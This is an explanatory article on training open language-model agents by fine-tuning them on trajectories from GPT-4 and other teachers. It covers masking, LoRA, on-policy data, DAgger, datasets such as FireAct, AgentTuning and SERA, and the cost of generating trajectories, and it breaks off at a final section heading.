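# Training language-model agents on their own trajectories instead of GPT-4's

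## Agents, trajectories and fine-tuning

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as a web search, a click or a shell command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input before the next choice. A developer can build an agent by giving an existing model instructions and a few worked examples, or by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on records of some agent's attempts at tasks.

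From 2023, many developers collected those records from GPT-4, a closed model that customers can use only through the service of its owner, OpenAI. They used the records to train open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2, whose parameters others can download, run and train further. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model (here the open one) learns from the outputs of a different, usually stronger, teacher model (here GPT-4). In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 this way to answer questions with a search engine. Another family of methods has no teacher, and the model learns from its own successful attempts. The format of the records and the training loss are much the same in both cases.

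### One trajectory, written out

The usual record alternates thoughts, actions and observations, a format that Yao, Zhao and colleagues proposed in *ReAct* (2022). Their question-answering agent had three actions. Search returns the opening sentences of a Wikipedia page, Lookup returns the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase, and Finish submits an answer. The example below shortens one of theirs. The agent is told that Allie Goertz wrote a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and is asked whom Matt Groening named him after.

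| Step | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | Model | I only need to find out where Milhouse's name comes from, so I will search for Milhouse. |
| Action 1 | Model | Search[Milhouse] |
| Observation 1 | Tool | Milhouse Van Houten is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*, created by Matt Groening. |
| Thought 2 | Model | This passage does not explain the name. The page may do so further down. |
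| Action 2 | Model | Lookup[named after] |
| Observation 2 | Tool | The character is named after Richard Nixon, the American president, who had Milhous as his middle name. |
| Thought 3 | Model | The answer is Richard Nixon. |
| Action 3 | Model | Finish[Richard Nixon] |

This is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. The run that produced it is a rollout. A thought only adds text for the model to read when it picks its next action, without affecting the outside world. Thought 2 shows how this helps, as the model uses it to make a new plan after the first search fails.

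How much thoughts help depends on the task. Yao and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM-540B with and without them. In a simulated household where tasks can take dozens of steps, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. On Wikipedia questions, thoughts raised its score only from 25.7% to 27.4%, and it scored 29.4% when it reasoned step by step from memory without using a tool. In a sample of trajectories that they read by hand, 6% of those that ended in a correct answer contained invented facts or reasoning, so checking only the final answer lets some bad records into a training set.

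### From trajectory to training text

To train on this record, a script joins the question and the eight rows into one text, marks which parts the model wrote, and cuts the whole into tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Call the tokens y₁ to y_N. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss

L = − Σᵢ mᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The factor mᵢ is a mask. It equals 1 for tokens in thoughts and actions and 0 for tokens in the question and the observations. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the student would have written something else.

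The student still reads masked tokens as context. It uses Observation 1 to predict Thought 2, but the loss excludes its predictions of Observation 1. Observations are masked because the environment supplies them, so a deployed agent never has to write them. If Observation 2 were not masked, the student would have to memorise the origin of Milhouse's name to lower the loss, though it can look up such facts with its search tool. Observations can also take up much of the text. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 50,000 command-line trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens.

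Masking only the environment is a convention that some researchers don't follow. The fine-tuning experiment in the original ReAct work also trained on observations. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) instead applies the loss above only to actions, with a separate penalty that keeps the thoughts close to those of the untrained model.

Many agent projects save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant. On GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

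It is less clear whether the saving reduces quality. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the small matrices could hold. Chen and colleagues saw a gap even with only 500 trajectories. Llama-2-7B answered 26.2% of test questions correctly after LoRA and 30.2% after full fine-tuning. The two results may not conflict. In its supervised experiments, Thinking Machines measured loss rather than success at tasks, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning only with the right settings, including a learning rate about ten times higher. Some published agent scores from LoRA runs may therefore be a few points below what training on the same trajectories could have achieved.

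### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate every unmasked token in a trajectory, whether or not that step helped. Reinforcement learning has no target text. Instead, the student attempts the task, usually several times, and a verifier scores each trajectory. The verifier is whatever decides if an attempt succeeded. The update then makes the tokens of better-than-average attempts more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Rejection fine-tuning is between the two methods, since it discards the student's failed rollouts and trains it to imitate the rest.

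Imitation gets several thousand targets from a trajectory of several thousand tokens, while reinforcement learning may get only a pass-or-fail verdict, a single bit that does not locate the mistake. Reinforcement learning also needs that verdict to train at all, and many environments do not provide one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web form that appears to go through, but the agent gets no sign of whether it filled in each field correctly.

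Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the effects of choices made in the first stage sometimes appear only after the second. When Zhang and colleagues removed the usual mask from observations, their models performed about the same on command-line tasks after supervised fine-tuning. After identical reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained without the mask solved 7.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the masked version. At 8 billion parameters, the unmasked version was slightly worse on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with sixteen attempts at each task (27.0% against 23.6%). The gains are modest and mixed, and many agent-tuning projects of 2023 had no reinforcement learning stage.

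### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions. Here, the policy is the model. Data are on-policy when they come from the model being trained and off-policy when they come from another source. If that model is Llama 2, GPT-4's trajectories are off-policy, while Llama 2's own are on-policy, at least until training has changed the model enough that it would no longer write the same thing.

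Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they are played in positions that a novice will rarely reach. An agent trained on GPT-4's trajectories has the same problem, because each of its actions affects what it reads next. Suppose the agent opens the wrong file at step 3. GPT-4 never opened that file, so no training example shows what to do from there. The agent is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data.

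Suppose a student has a 1% chance of deviating from its teacher at each step of a 30-step task. The expected number of bad steps is 0.3 if the student recovers immediately from every slip, but about 4.2 if one slip spoils every step after it. Doubling the task to 60 steps doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by about 3.6. In general, an error rate of ε over H steps can lead to a total loss of order εH². Ross and Bagnell proved this in 2010, and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that they also showed this bound is the best possible for plain imitation.

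The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The student acts, wholly or in part, and the teacher states what it would have done in each situation that comes up. The student then trains on those corrections. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the idea to agents that repair software and set the main recipes side by side according to who reaches the situations and who supplies the actions:

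| Recipe | Who reaches the situations | Who supplies the actions | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher trajectories | Teacher | Teacher | Always 1 |
| DAgger | Student and teacher in turns | Teacher | Always 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student | How much likelier the action is under the teacher than under the student |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How far the result beat expectations |

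How much the compounding matters in practice is disputed. The εH² figure describes a worst case, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case even a teacher who answers questions during training cannot improve on plain imitation. This is compatible with DAgger's better guarantees, because advice on how to recover helps only where recovery is possible. An agent can recover from a useless search, but perhaps not from deleting a database. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the many experiments in which DAgger outperformed plain imitation rarely isolated the effect of the training loss, so the length of the task may not explain the results.

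There is direct evidence of the drift in language agents. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, turned software-repair trajectories into vectors and found that student and teacher moved further apart as the work went on. They then let the student begin each task and had the teacher take over at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher took over and fixed it. Training on the teacher's part of these trajectories raised the share of problems solved by a relative 13 to 14% compared with training on ordinary teacher trajectories. Li and colleagues' version of DAgger beat the best competing method by about four percentage points.

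Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own trajectories, which are on-policy by construction, and found that this could make the model markedly worse even when they kept only the successes. Their students tended to fall into loops, reading one file after another in small pieces, and some of those runs still passed the tests. A student's own trajectories match the situations it will meet, but they also contain its bad habits. The corrective recipes avoid this by keeping a teacher available throughout training, which makes the student more dependent on it. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, so Li and colleagues rule out closed models such as GPT.

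### The test environments

The same few benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- **HotpotQA**: factual questions whose answers require at least two Wikipedia passages.
- **ScienceQA**: multiple-choice science questions from school curricula, some of them with pictures.
- **ALFWorld**: a text game in which the agent does chores in a simulated house, such as finding an object and heating it.
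- **WebShop**: a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that fits a written request.
- **WebArena**: working copies of common kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum, on which the agent carries out everyday tasks.
- **tau-bench**: customer-service conversations in which the agent must help a simulated customer, use the company's tools and obey its rules.
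- **SWE-bench Verified**: 500 real software problems from GitHub that human reviewers confirmed as solvable, with hidden tests to check the agent's repair.

### Who produces the trajectories

In *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort training trajectories by origin: human experts, strong models such as GPT-4, an agent's own exploration, and groups of agents working together. But a single label per dataset can hide who did what, because making a trajectory involves four jobs: writing the task, acting on it, writing the reasoning that goes with the actions, and judging whether the attempt succeeded. A student model may do all the acting while GPT-4 writes the tasks or judges the results, in which case the trainer still pays for GPT-4 and depends on it, though less. For any of these methods, the question is therefore who or what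 does each job, and how that affects the cost of training, the trainer's independence and how good the agent can become.

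## How GPT-4 trajectories were used to train open models

### Why developers needed a teacher

Most open models of 2023 were too weak as agents to supply their own training data. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database and ALFWorld, and found a wide gap between the best commercial models and the open ones. On the same benchmark, *AgentBank* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported overall scores of 4.01 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for Llama-2-7B.

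Many of the failures were basic. Agents ignored the required output format, picked actions that didn't exist, or repeated themselves until they ran out of turns. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Llama-2-70B responded to an error message about its function call by telling the user to implement the function.

Rejection fine-tuning yields few training examples when a model rarely succeeds. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B completed 2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78% for GPT-4. At 2%, one attempt at each of the 954 ALFWorld training tasks they used would have produced about 19 successes. Sampling more attempts helps only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on questions about a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), Llama 2 scored zero at all three sizes. Liu and colleagues suggested training open models on high-quality data such as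 GPT-4's outputs, and by the end of 2023 two groups had done this with full agent trajectories.

### FireAct: 500 trajectories from one dataset

For FireAct, Chen and colleagues drew 2,000 questions at random from HotpotQA's training set. They showed GPT-4 a few worked examples in the ReAct format and gave it a tool that returned a short snippet from Google. Each attempt could take at most 11 steps. HotpotQA has a reference answer for every question, so a script can pick out the successful trajectories, though the team also mention human validation. GPT-4 answered 42% of test questions correctly in this format. At that rate, 500 successes would take about 1,200 attempts.

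Some experiments also added GPT-4 answers from other prompting methods to the training data, after converting them to ReAct form. For example, if GPT-4 had reasoned to an answer without searching, its reasoning became a single thought and its answer the final action. This let one student model learn both to search and to answer directly when it already knew enough.

In the main experiment, fine-tuning on 500 ReAct trajectories raised Llama-2-7B's HotpotQA score from 14.8% to 26.2% by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference text. Llama-2-13B rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, passing GPT-3.5, which scored 31.4% with prompting alone. The standard errors were around two points, so the gains from fine-tuning are unlikely to be due to chance. None of the fine-tuned models reached GPT-4's 42%.

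GPT-3.5 reached about 35% after fine-tuning on only 100 trajectories, but the open Llama models reached useful scores only at 500. With 100 or 200, they could not learn even the ReAct format, so part of what they learned from the trajectories was how to write a valid action.

Fine-tuning also helped the student models handle tool failures. When the search tool returned "None" half the time, GPT-3.5's score fell from 31.4% to 20.8% with prompting, but only from 39.2% to 33.6% after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4's trajectories included useless searches and ways to recover from them. Teacher data can thus cover some mistakes, but only the kinds that the teacher makes and recovers from.

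Training on one dataset made the 7B FireAct model worse at other agent tasks. In *Agent-FLAN*, a follow-up from a different group, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 9.3 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, compared with 27.4 for the original Llama-2-7B. On WebArena, the score fell from 1.2% to 0.25%.

### AgentTuning: six environments

Zeng and colleagues wanted a student model that could handle many kinds of task. They collected trajectories in six environments to make a dataset called AgentInstruct, then used it to train Llama 2 models called AgentLM. Four of the environments came with training tasks, but the team had to create them for the other two, the Linux terminal and the database.

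For each Linux task, GPT-4 wrote a problem, a script to set up the machine, a reference solution and a way to check the result. A second instance of GPT-4 then attempted the problem, and the researchers kept its trajectory if its result agreed with the reference solution. This comparison doesn't catch errors that both instances make.

Most of the database tasks came from BIRD, an existing collection of questions with reference SQL queries. For some trajectories, GPT-4 worked on the question and a script compared its result with that of the reference query. For others, the reference query became the agent's action, and GPT-4 only filled in the thoughts afterwards. These trajectories are correct as long as the reference query is.

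Zeng and colleagues usually gave GPT-4 one complete worked example and then had it act step by step. If it wrote a malformed action, a script substituted the most similar valid one. Each finished trajectory received a reward between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored 1. For Mind2Web, a set of tasks recorded on real websites, they lowered the threshold to two-thirds because so few attempts scored higher.

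| Environment | Who wrote the tasks | Instructions | Trajectories kept | Share | GPT-4's test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Existing dataset | 954 | 336 | 35.2% | 78.0 |
| WebShop | Existing dataset | 1,485 | 351 | 23.6% | 58.6 |
| Mind2Web | Existing dataset | 23,378 | 122 | 0.5% | 22.6 |
| Knowledge graph | Existing dataset | 2,501 | 324 | 13.0% | 52.1 |
| Linux terminal | GPT-4 | 647 | 195 | 30.1% | 36.8 |
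| Database | GPT-4 | 1,074 | 178 | 16.6% | 33.7 |
| Database | BIRD | 5,302 | 360 | 6.8% | 33.7 |
| Total | | 35,341 | 1,866 | 5.3% | |

The 35,341 figure counts instructions, and GPT-4 probably didn't attempt them all, so the 5.3% shouldn't be read as its success rate. GPT-4 solved 78% of ALFWorld test tasks. If it had tried all 954 training tasks and done as well, about 744 trajectories would have passed, but only 336 were kept. The kept totals for four of the seven rows also fall between 324 and 360, which would be an odd coincidence if success rates alone had determined them. Song and colleagues nonetheless come close to treating the 5.3% as a success rate when they write that AgentInstruct lost over 90% of its trajectories to GPT failures.

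Mind2Web distorts the total further because it supplies two-thirds of the instructions but under 7% of the trajectories. The team also ran part of it with GPT-3.5 to save money. Without Mind2Web, the share kept is 14.6%, which is still not a success rate because some BIRD trajectories started from a correct query. The last column of the table is a better guide to how often GPT-4 succeeded, but only for ALFWorld, the terminal and the database, since the other environments give partial credit.

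The reward filter helped. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on filtered and on unfiltered trajectories. To compare models across tasks, they rescaled each task's scores so that the average model scored 1. On new tasks from the six training environments, Llama-2-7B scored 1.96 with the filter and 1.34 without it. In six environments that the training data did not cover, it scored 0.65 with the filter and 0.47 without it.

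### What the trajectories contributed

AgentLM's training mix was 20% agent trajectories and 80% ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. Zeng and colleagues chose this ratio by training the 7B model on different mixes and taking the one that did best in the unfamiliar environments. Because those environments were used to choose the ratio, the scores there may be slightly inflated.

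The team also trained models on each part of the mix alone. These are the scores in the unfamiliar environments:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat model) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20% trajectories, 80% conversations | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

On the same scale, GPT-3.5 scored 1.49 and GPT-4 scored 2.13. The 70B student came close to GPT-3.5 on tasks unlike those in its training data, and the trajectories account for much of the gain. At 7B and 13B, adding the trajectories to the conversations gave almost no further improvement, and training on the trajectories alone made the models much worse.

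Of the roughly 61,000 conversations, 57,096 were with GPT-3.5 and 3,670 with GPT-4. All of AgentLM's fine-tuning data therefore came at least partly from OpenAI's models, including the 80% unrelated to agents.

The gains were far larger in the environments that the trajectories covered. On ALFWorld, the 7B model rose from 2% to 84%, passing its teacher's 78%. A student can outperform its teacher because the filter removes the teacher's failures before training. But the test had only 50 tasks, and six of them were nearly identical to text in the training data. For example, one test task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, while a training task was to heat the mug and put it there.

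### Larger datasets and a hidden bias

Discarding GPT-4's failed trajectories also removes the tasks that are hard for it. Song and colleagues call this difficulty bias and looked for it in AgentInstruct's WebShop tasks. An untrained Llama-2-7B scored 17.8 on a sample of those tasks and 15.8 on the official test set, so the training tasks seem easier. The difference is small, though, and comes from one environment and a few hundred tasks.

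The AgentBank dataset has 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks and relies less on GPT-4 solving problems unaided. When GPT-4 failed at certain programming tasks, the AgentBank team showed it the failed attempt and the correct answer, asked it to try again, and ran the new actions to confirm that they worked. For two household simulations, a search program found the actions. Where a dataset already contained worked solutions, GPT-3.5 rewrote many of them as agent steps.

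Llama-2-7B scored 29.5 in unfamiliar environments after training on a mix that was 80% AgentBank, compared with 21.9 for AgentLM-7B on the same tests. Song and colleagues also found that training on AgentBank alone improved results in unfamiliar environments, which contradicts the AgentTuning result for small models. The most likely reason is that AgentBank is larger and more varied, but the two teams tested on different tasks.

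Agent-FLAN added more tool-use trajectories to AgentTuning's data. It found that models quickly memorised the rigid ReAct format but learned the reasoning poorly, so it rewrote the trajectories as ordinary conversation. It also added examples in which the right response was to use no tool. On held-out tests, Llama-2-7B trained this way scored 41.7 overall, compared with 38.2 when trained with AgentTuning's method on the same amount of data.

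### The four jobs

These projects all used OpenAI's models, but they divided the four jobs differently, as the table below shows. Writing a task includes preparing any files or settings it needs. A model can write the reasoning during the attempt or afterwards. A model can judge an attempt by reading the trajectory, or indirectly by writing the reference solution or test that a script uses to check it.

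| Job | FireAct | AgentTuning | AgentBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Existing dataset | Existing datasets; GPT-4 for the terminal and some database tasks | Existing datasets |
| Acting | GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-4; GPT-3.5 for part of Mind2Web; reference queries for some database tasks | GPT-4, existing solutions or a search program |
| Writing the reasoning | GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-4 | Mostly GPT-3.5 |
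| Judging | Reference answers, with some human checks | Environment rewards and reference answers, some of which GPT-4 wrote | Reference answers and environment rewards |

In FireAct, GPT-4 only acted and reasoned. In AgentTuning's terminal tasks it did all four jobs, and the environment merely ran the commands.

In AgentBank, Song and colleagues often produced the reasoning separately from the actions, which provides some evidence of how much the reasoning matters. When they removed it, Llama-2-7B's score barely changed on familiar tasks (41.6 to 41.2) but fell from 29.5 to 22.8 on unfamiliar ones. Which model wrote the reasoning mattered much less. Students scored 58.5 on an SQL task and 63.4 on WebShop with GPT-4's reasoning, and 58.8 and 63.2 with GPT-3.5's. Explaining an action that is already known to be right is easier than finding it, so writing the reasoning may be one of the easier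 jobs to do without a strong teacher.

### Teacher-made trajectories in 2026

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories is still common. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the prevailing way to fine-tune agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the traditional approach and recent work as moving towards reinforcement learning. These descriptions are compatible because developers often use both methods.

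It is harder to say which teachers are most common. OpenAI's newer models remain in use, though not always to generate trajectories. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 6,196 existing trajectories and judge which steps each final answer depended on. Their student averaged 50.0% accuracy when trained on the trajectories with dead ends removed, compared with 48.4% when trained on the unedited ones, and used 30% fewer tokens per question.

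### Does the student learn the task or the interface?

Researchers usually test an agent with the same action names and formats used in its training. A high score could therefore mean that the agent has learned what its tools do, or only that it has memorised which words tend to follow which. To distinguish between the two, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in 16 environments. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. The tasks and the effects of each action stayed the same, and the instructions still explained what every action did.

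The AgentLM models, which were trained with AgentTuning, scored much lower when names were replaced with synonyms or symbols. On WebShop, AgentLM-13B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. On database tasks, AgentLM-70B fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which did not have this training, improved slightly on WebShop under both changes, which suggests that the new names did not make the task harder in general. However, GPT-3.5 is an imperfect control because it is a different model from Llama 2, which AgentLM is based on. GPT-5-mini also did not have this training, yet it fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on WebShop with symbols.

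A second experiment has a better control. Gu and colleagues tested newer open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, before and after fine-tuning them on trajectories from the AgentGym benchmark. Each cell below gives Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training. ScienceWorld is a text game about school science experiments.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
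| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |
| Maze | 80.0 → 16.0 | 64.0 → 28.0 | 72.0 → 24.0 |

On WebShop, the model kept almost all of its improvement under the new names, so it had learned something about shopping. On ScienceWorld, it kept less than half. On ALFWorld, training improved performance with the original names but reduced it with any others. In the maze game and the word-guessing game Wordle, training made the model far worse even with the original names. Imitation can evidently make a model worse at a task it already does well, which was rarely a concern with Llama 2.

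In failed attempts, trained agents kept writing "click" after the environment had rejected it and listed the valid actions. Untrained agents almost never used the old names. Gu and colleagues also ran a test in which both names worked, and measured how strongly each agent preferred the old one. For each task they computed (a + 1)/(b + 1), where a is the number of times the agent used the old name and b the number of times it used the new one, and took the geometric mean over tasks. A value of 1 means no preference. On ALFWorld, AgentLM-13B scored 15.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96.

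On WebShop, however, AgentLM-13B scored exactly 1.00, even though renaming the actions there had ruined its results. That score is hard to explain if the agent kept using the old names. The agent may have made few valid calls under either name, since the formula also gives 1 when both counts are zero.

Longer training can undo some of the damage. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight passes through the data, its database score with the original action names rose at first while its scores with the new names fell. The scores with the new names recovered in later passes, though the recovery was weaker on terminal tasks. A developer who watches only the usual benchmark score could therefore stop training when the agent still depends heavily on familiar wording. Removing the teacher would not by itself prevent this, because a model trained on its own trajectories in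 a single environment also encounters the same action names every time.

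## What trajectories cost to produce

A trajectory costs more to generate than a single reply of the same length because the model keeps no memory between calls. At every turn, the agent program sends it the whole record so far (the instructions, the task and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations), and the owner of a closed model charges for every token. In a ten-turn task, the developer pays for the model's first thought once as output and nine more times as input.

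### The price of resending the history

Suppose the instructions and the task take up c tokens, each turn adds d tokens to the record, and the attempt lasts T turns. The model reads c tokens at turn 1, c + d at turn 2, and c + (T − 1)d at turn T. The sum is

input tokens = cT + dT(T − 1)/2

The fixed prompt contributes cT tokens, which grows linearly with the number of turns, and the history contributes the rest, which grows roughly quadratically. With c = 2,000, d = 500 and T = 10, the prompt accounts for 20,000 tokens and the history for 22,500, for a total of 42,500. The finished record contains only 7,000.

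Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) listed GPT-4 at $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. At those rates, the input for a 10-turn trajectory that starts with a 2,000-token prompt and grows by 500 tokens per turn would have cost about $1.28, because each call resends the full history. If the model writes 100 of the 500 tokens in each turn and the environment supplies the rest, the output adds $0.06, for a total of about $1.34. A single reply with 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would have cost $0.36.

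These rates applied to the version of GPT-4 that could handle at most 8,192 tokens of text in one call. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still lists the same prices and limit. The ten-turn example fits within that limit, but a fourteenth turn would exceed it. Longer tasks needed the 32,000-token version, which cost twice as much per token. The input for a 30-turn attempt on that version would have cost $16.65, 13 times as much as the input for the ten-turn attempt.

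The developer also pays for failed attempts, so each kept trajectory costs the price of one attempt divided by the share of attempts good enough to keep. In the FireAct experiments, GPT-4 answered 42% of HotpotQA test questions correctly. At that rate, if an attempt costs $1.34, each kept trajectory costs $3.18, and 500 of them cost about $1,600. FireAct's real bill was probably lower, because its search tool returned only short snippets. AgentTuning's kept share of 5.3% would raise the price to about $25 per trajectory, but GPT-4 probably didn't attempt all the tasks included in that percentage.

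Dividing by p assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Agents that get stuck often continue until they reach the turn limit, so failures can cost more. If a success costs s and a failure costs f, the price per kept trajectory is

s + f(1 − p)/p

If successes still take 10 turns but failures take 13, each failure costs $2.03, and the cost per kept trajectory rises from $3.18 to $4.14.

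### A cost breakdown from 2026

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) gives an itemised cost estimate for agents that repair and edit software. The paper counts the tokens in 100 trajectories from SWE-smith, an earlier dataset for which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed artificial bugs, and rescales the counts to a 32,000-token window. The average trajectory took 35 calls and contained about 32,000 distinct tokens. The service would bill for about 781,000 tokens over those calls, so the developer would pay for each distinct token about 24 times on average.

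About 749,000 of those tokens qualify for a caching discount. The service stores its intermediate results for the start of the record and reuses them when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charged $3.00 per million new input tokens for Sonnet 3.7 and $0.30 per million cached ones. Without the discount, resending the history would have cost $2.25 per trajectory instead of 22 cents.

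Shen and colleagues then applied the same token counts to GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Developers can pay Z.ai to run these models or rent GPUs and run them themselves.

| Cost per trajectory | Claude Sonnet 3.7, paid service | GLM-4.5-Air, paid service | GLM-4.6, paid service | GLM-4.5-Air, rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resent history | $0.225 | $0.023 | $0.082 | |
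| New tool results | $0.073 | $0.005 | $0.015 | |
| Model's output | $0.115 | $0.008 | $0.017 | |
| Writing the task | $0.054 | | | |
| All generation | $0.467 | $0.036 | $0.114 | $0.131 |
| Training the student | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 | $0.056 |
| Total | $0.523 | $0.092 | $0.170 | $0.187 |

The total falls from $0.52 with Sonnet to $0.09 with GLM-4.5-Air. At the lower price, training the student on a trajectory costs more than generating it, so an even cheaper teacher would save little.

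The table makes the GLM models look slightly cheaper than they are. It includes the cost of writing the task for SWE-smith but omits the cost of the equivalent step for SERA. It also counts only one agent run per trajectory, while SERA's method needs two.

### What SERA did with cheap trajectories

To make SWE-smith's tasks, a program inserts a bug into a codebase, and a model describes the problem. The teacher then tries to fix the bug, and the codebase's automated tests check the repair. Each codebase therefore needs working tests and a machine set up to run them.

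SERA doesn't use the tests. Shen and colleagues pick a function from one of 121 codebases and tell the teacher that it has a type of bug picked at random from a list of 51. The function may have no such bug, and the teacher often tidies the code or improves its documentation instead. The teacher then describes its change in the style of a pull request. In a second run, the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change again.

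A script compares the two sets of edits. If P₁ is the set of lines changed in the first run and P₂ the set changed in the second, the score is

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

If the first run changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.6. A high score shows that the teacher could reproduce its change from the description, but not that the change was correct. The teacher writes the tasks and produces the actions and reasoning, and its first attempt serves as the reference answer.

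The student was Qwen3-32B, which solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. After training on 16,000 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air, it solved 46.6%, compared with 50.5% for the teacher. When trained on about 25,000 trajectories from the stronger GLM-4.6, it solved 49.5%, compared with 60.8% for that teacher. All these results use a 32,000-token window. With a 64,000-token window, the student trained on GLM-4.6 trajectories solved 54.2%.

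About two-thirds of the improvement with GLM-4.5-Air came from the first 1,500 trajectories. The costs below are for a GLM-4.5-Air teacher on rented GPUs and include training:

| Trajectories | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first $75 raised the score by nine percentage points, and the last $1,605 raised it by fewer than three. Predictions beyond the measured range are shaky. One appendix to the SERA paper puts the cost of matching the 50.0% scored by Devstral-Small-2, another open-weight coding model, at $15,000 on rented GPUs, while another appendix puts it at $47,000.

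These costs also leave out half the runs, because the student that reached 49.5% trained only on second runs, each of which needed a first run to define its task. Counting both raises the cost with GLM-4.6 from $0.17 to about $0.28 per training trajectory, unless the developer finds another use for the first runs.

SERA also saves money on filtering. In tests with up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained on trajectories with r = 0 did about as well as those trained on exact reproductions. If this holds, a developer can keep nearly every attempt, and p is close to 1. But the comparison had only three training runs per condition, and the difference was fairly close to statistically significant (p-value = 0.066). In AgentTuning, filtering by reward had clearly helped. Shen and colleagues suggest that a student first learns skills such as navigating a codebase, which even a wrong repair can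 teach, and that correctness may matter more later.

They also calculate that SERA matches SWE-smith's best score at a 57th of the cost, $60 instead of $3,395. Only a small part of that gap comes from the price per trajectory, which differs by a factor of 2.8 in this comparison. SWE-smith's best score of 32.6% came from an older student, Qwen 2.5-32B, and a different teacher. When both methods used Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4,776 trajectories, SERA's data were better, scoring 30.0% to SWE-smith's 25.3%. The factor of 57 therefore reflects the change of models as well as the better data.

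### Other prices per trajectory

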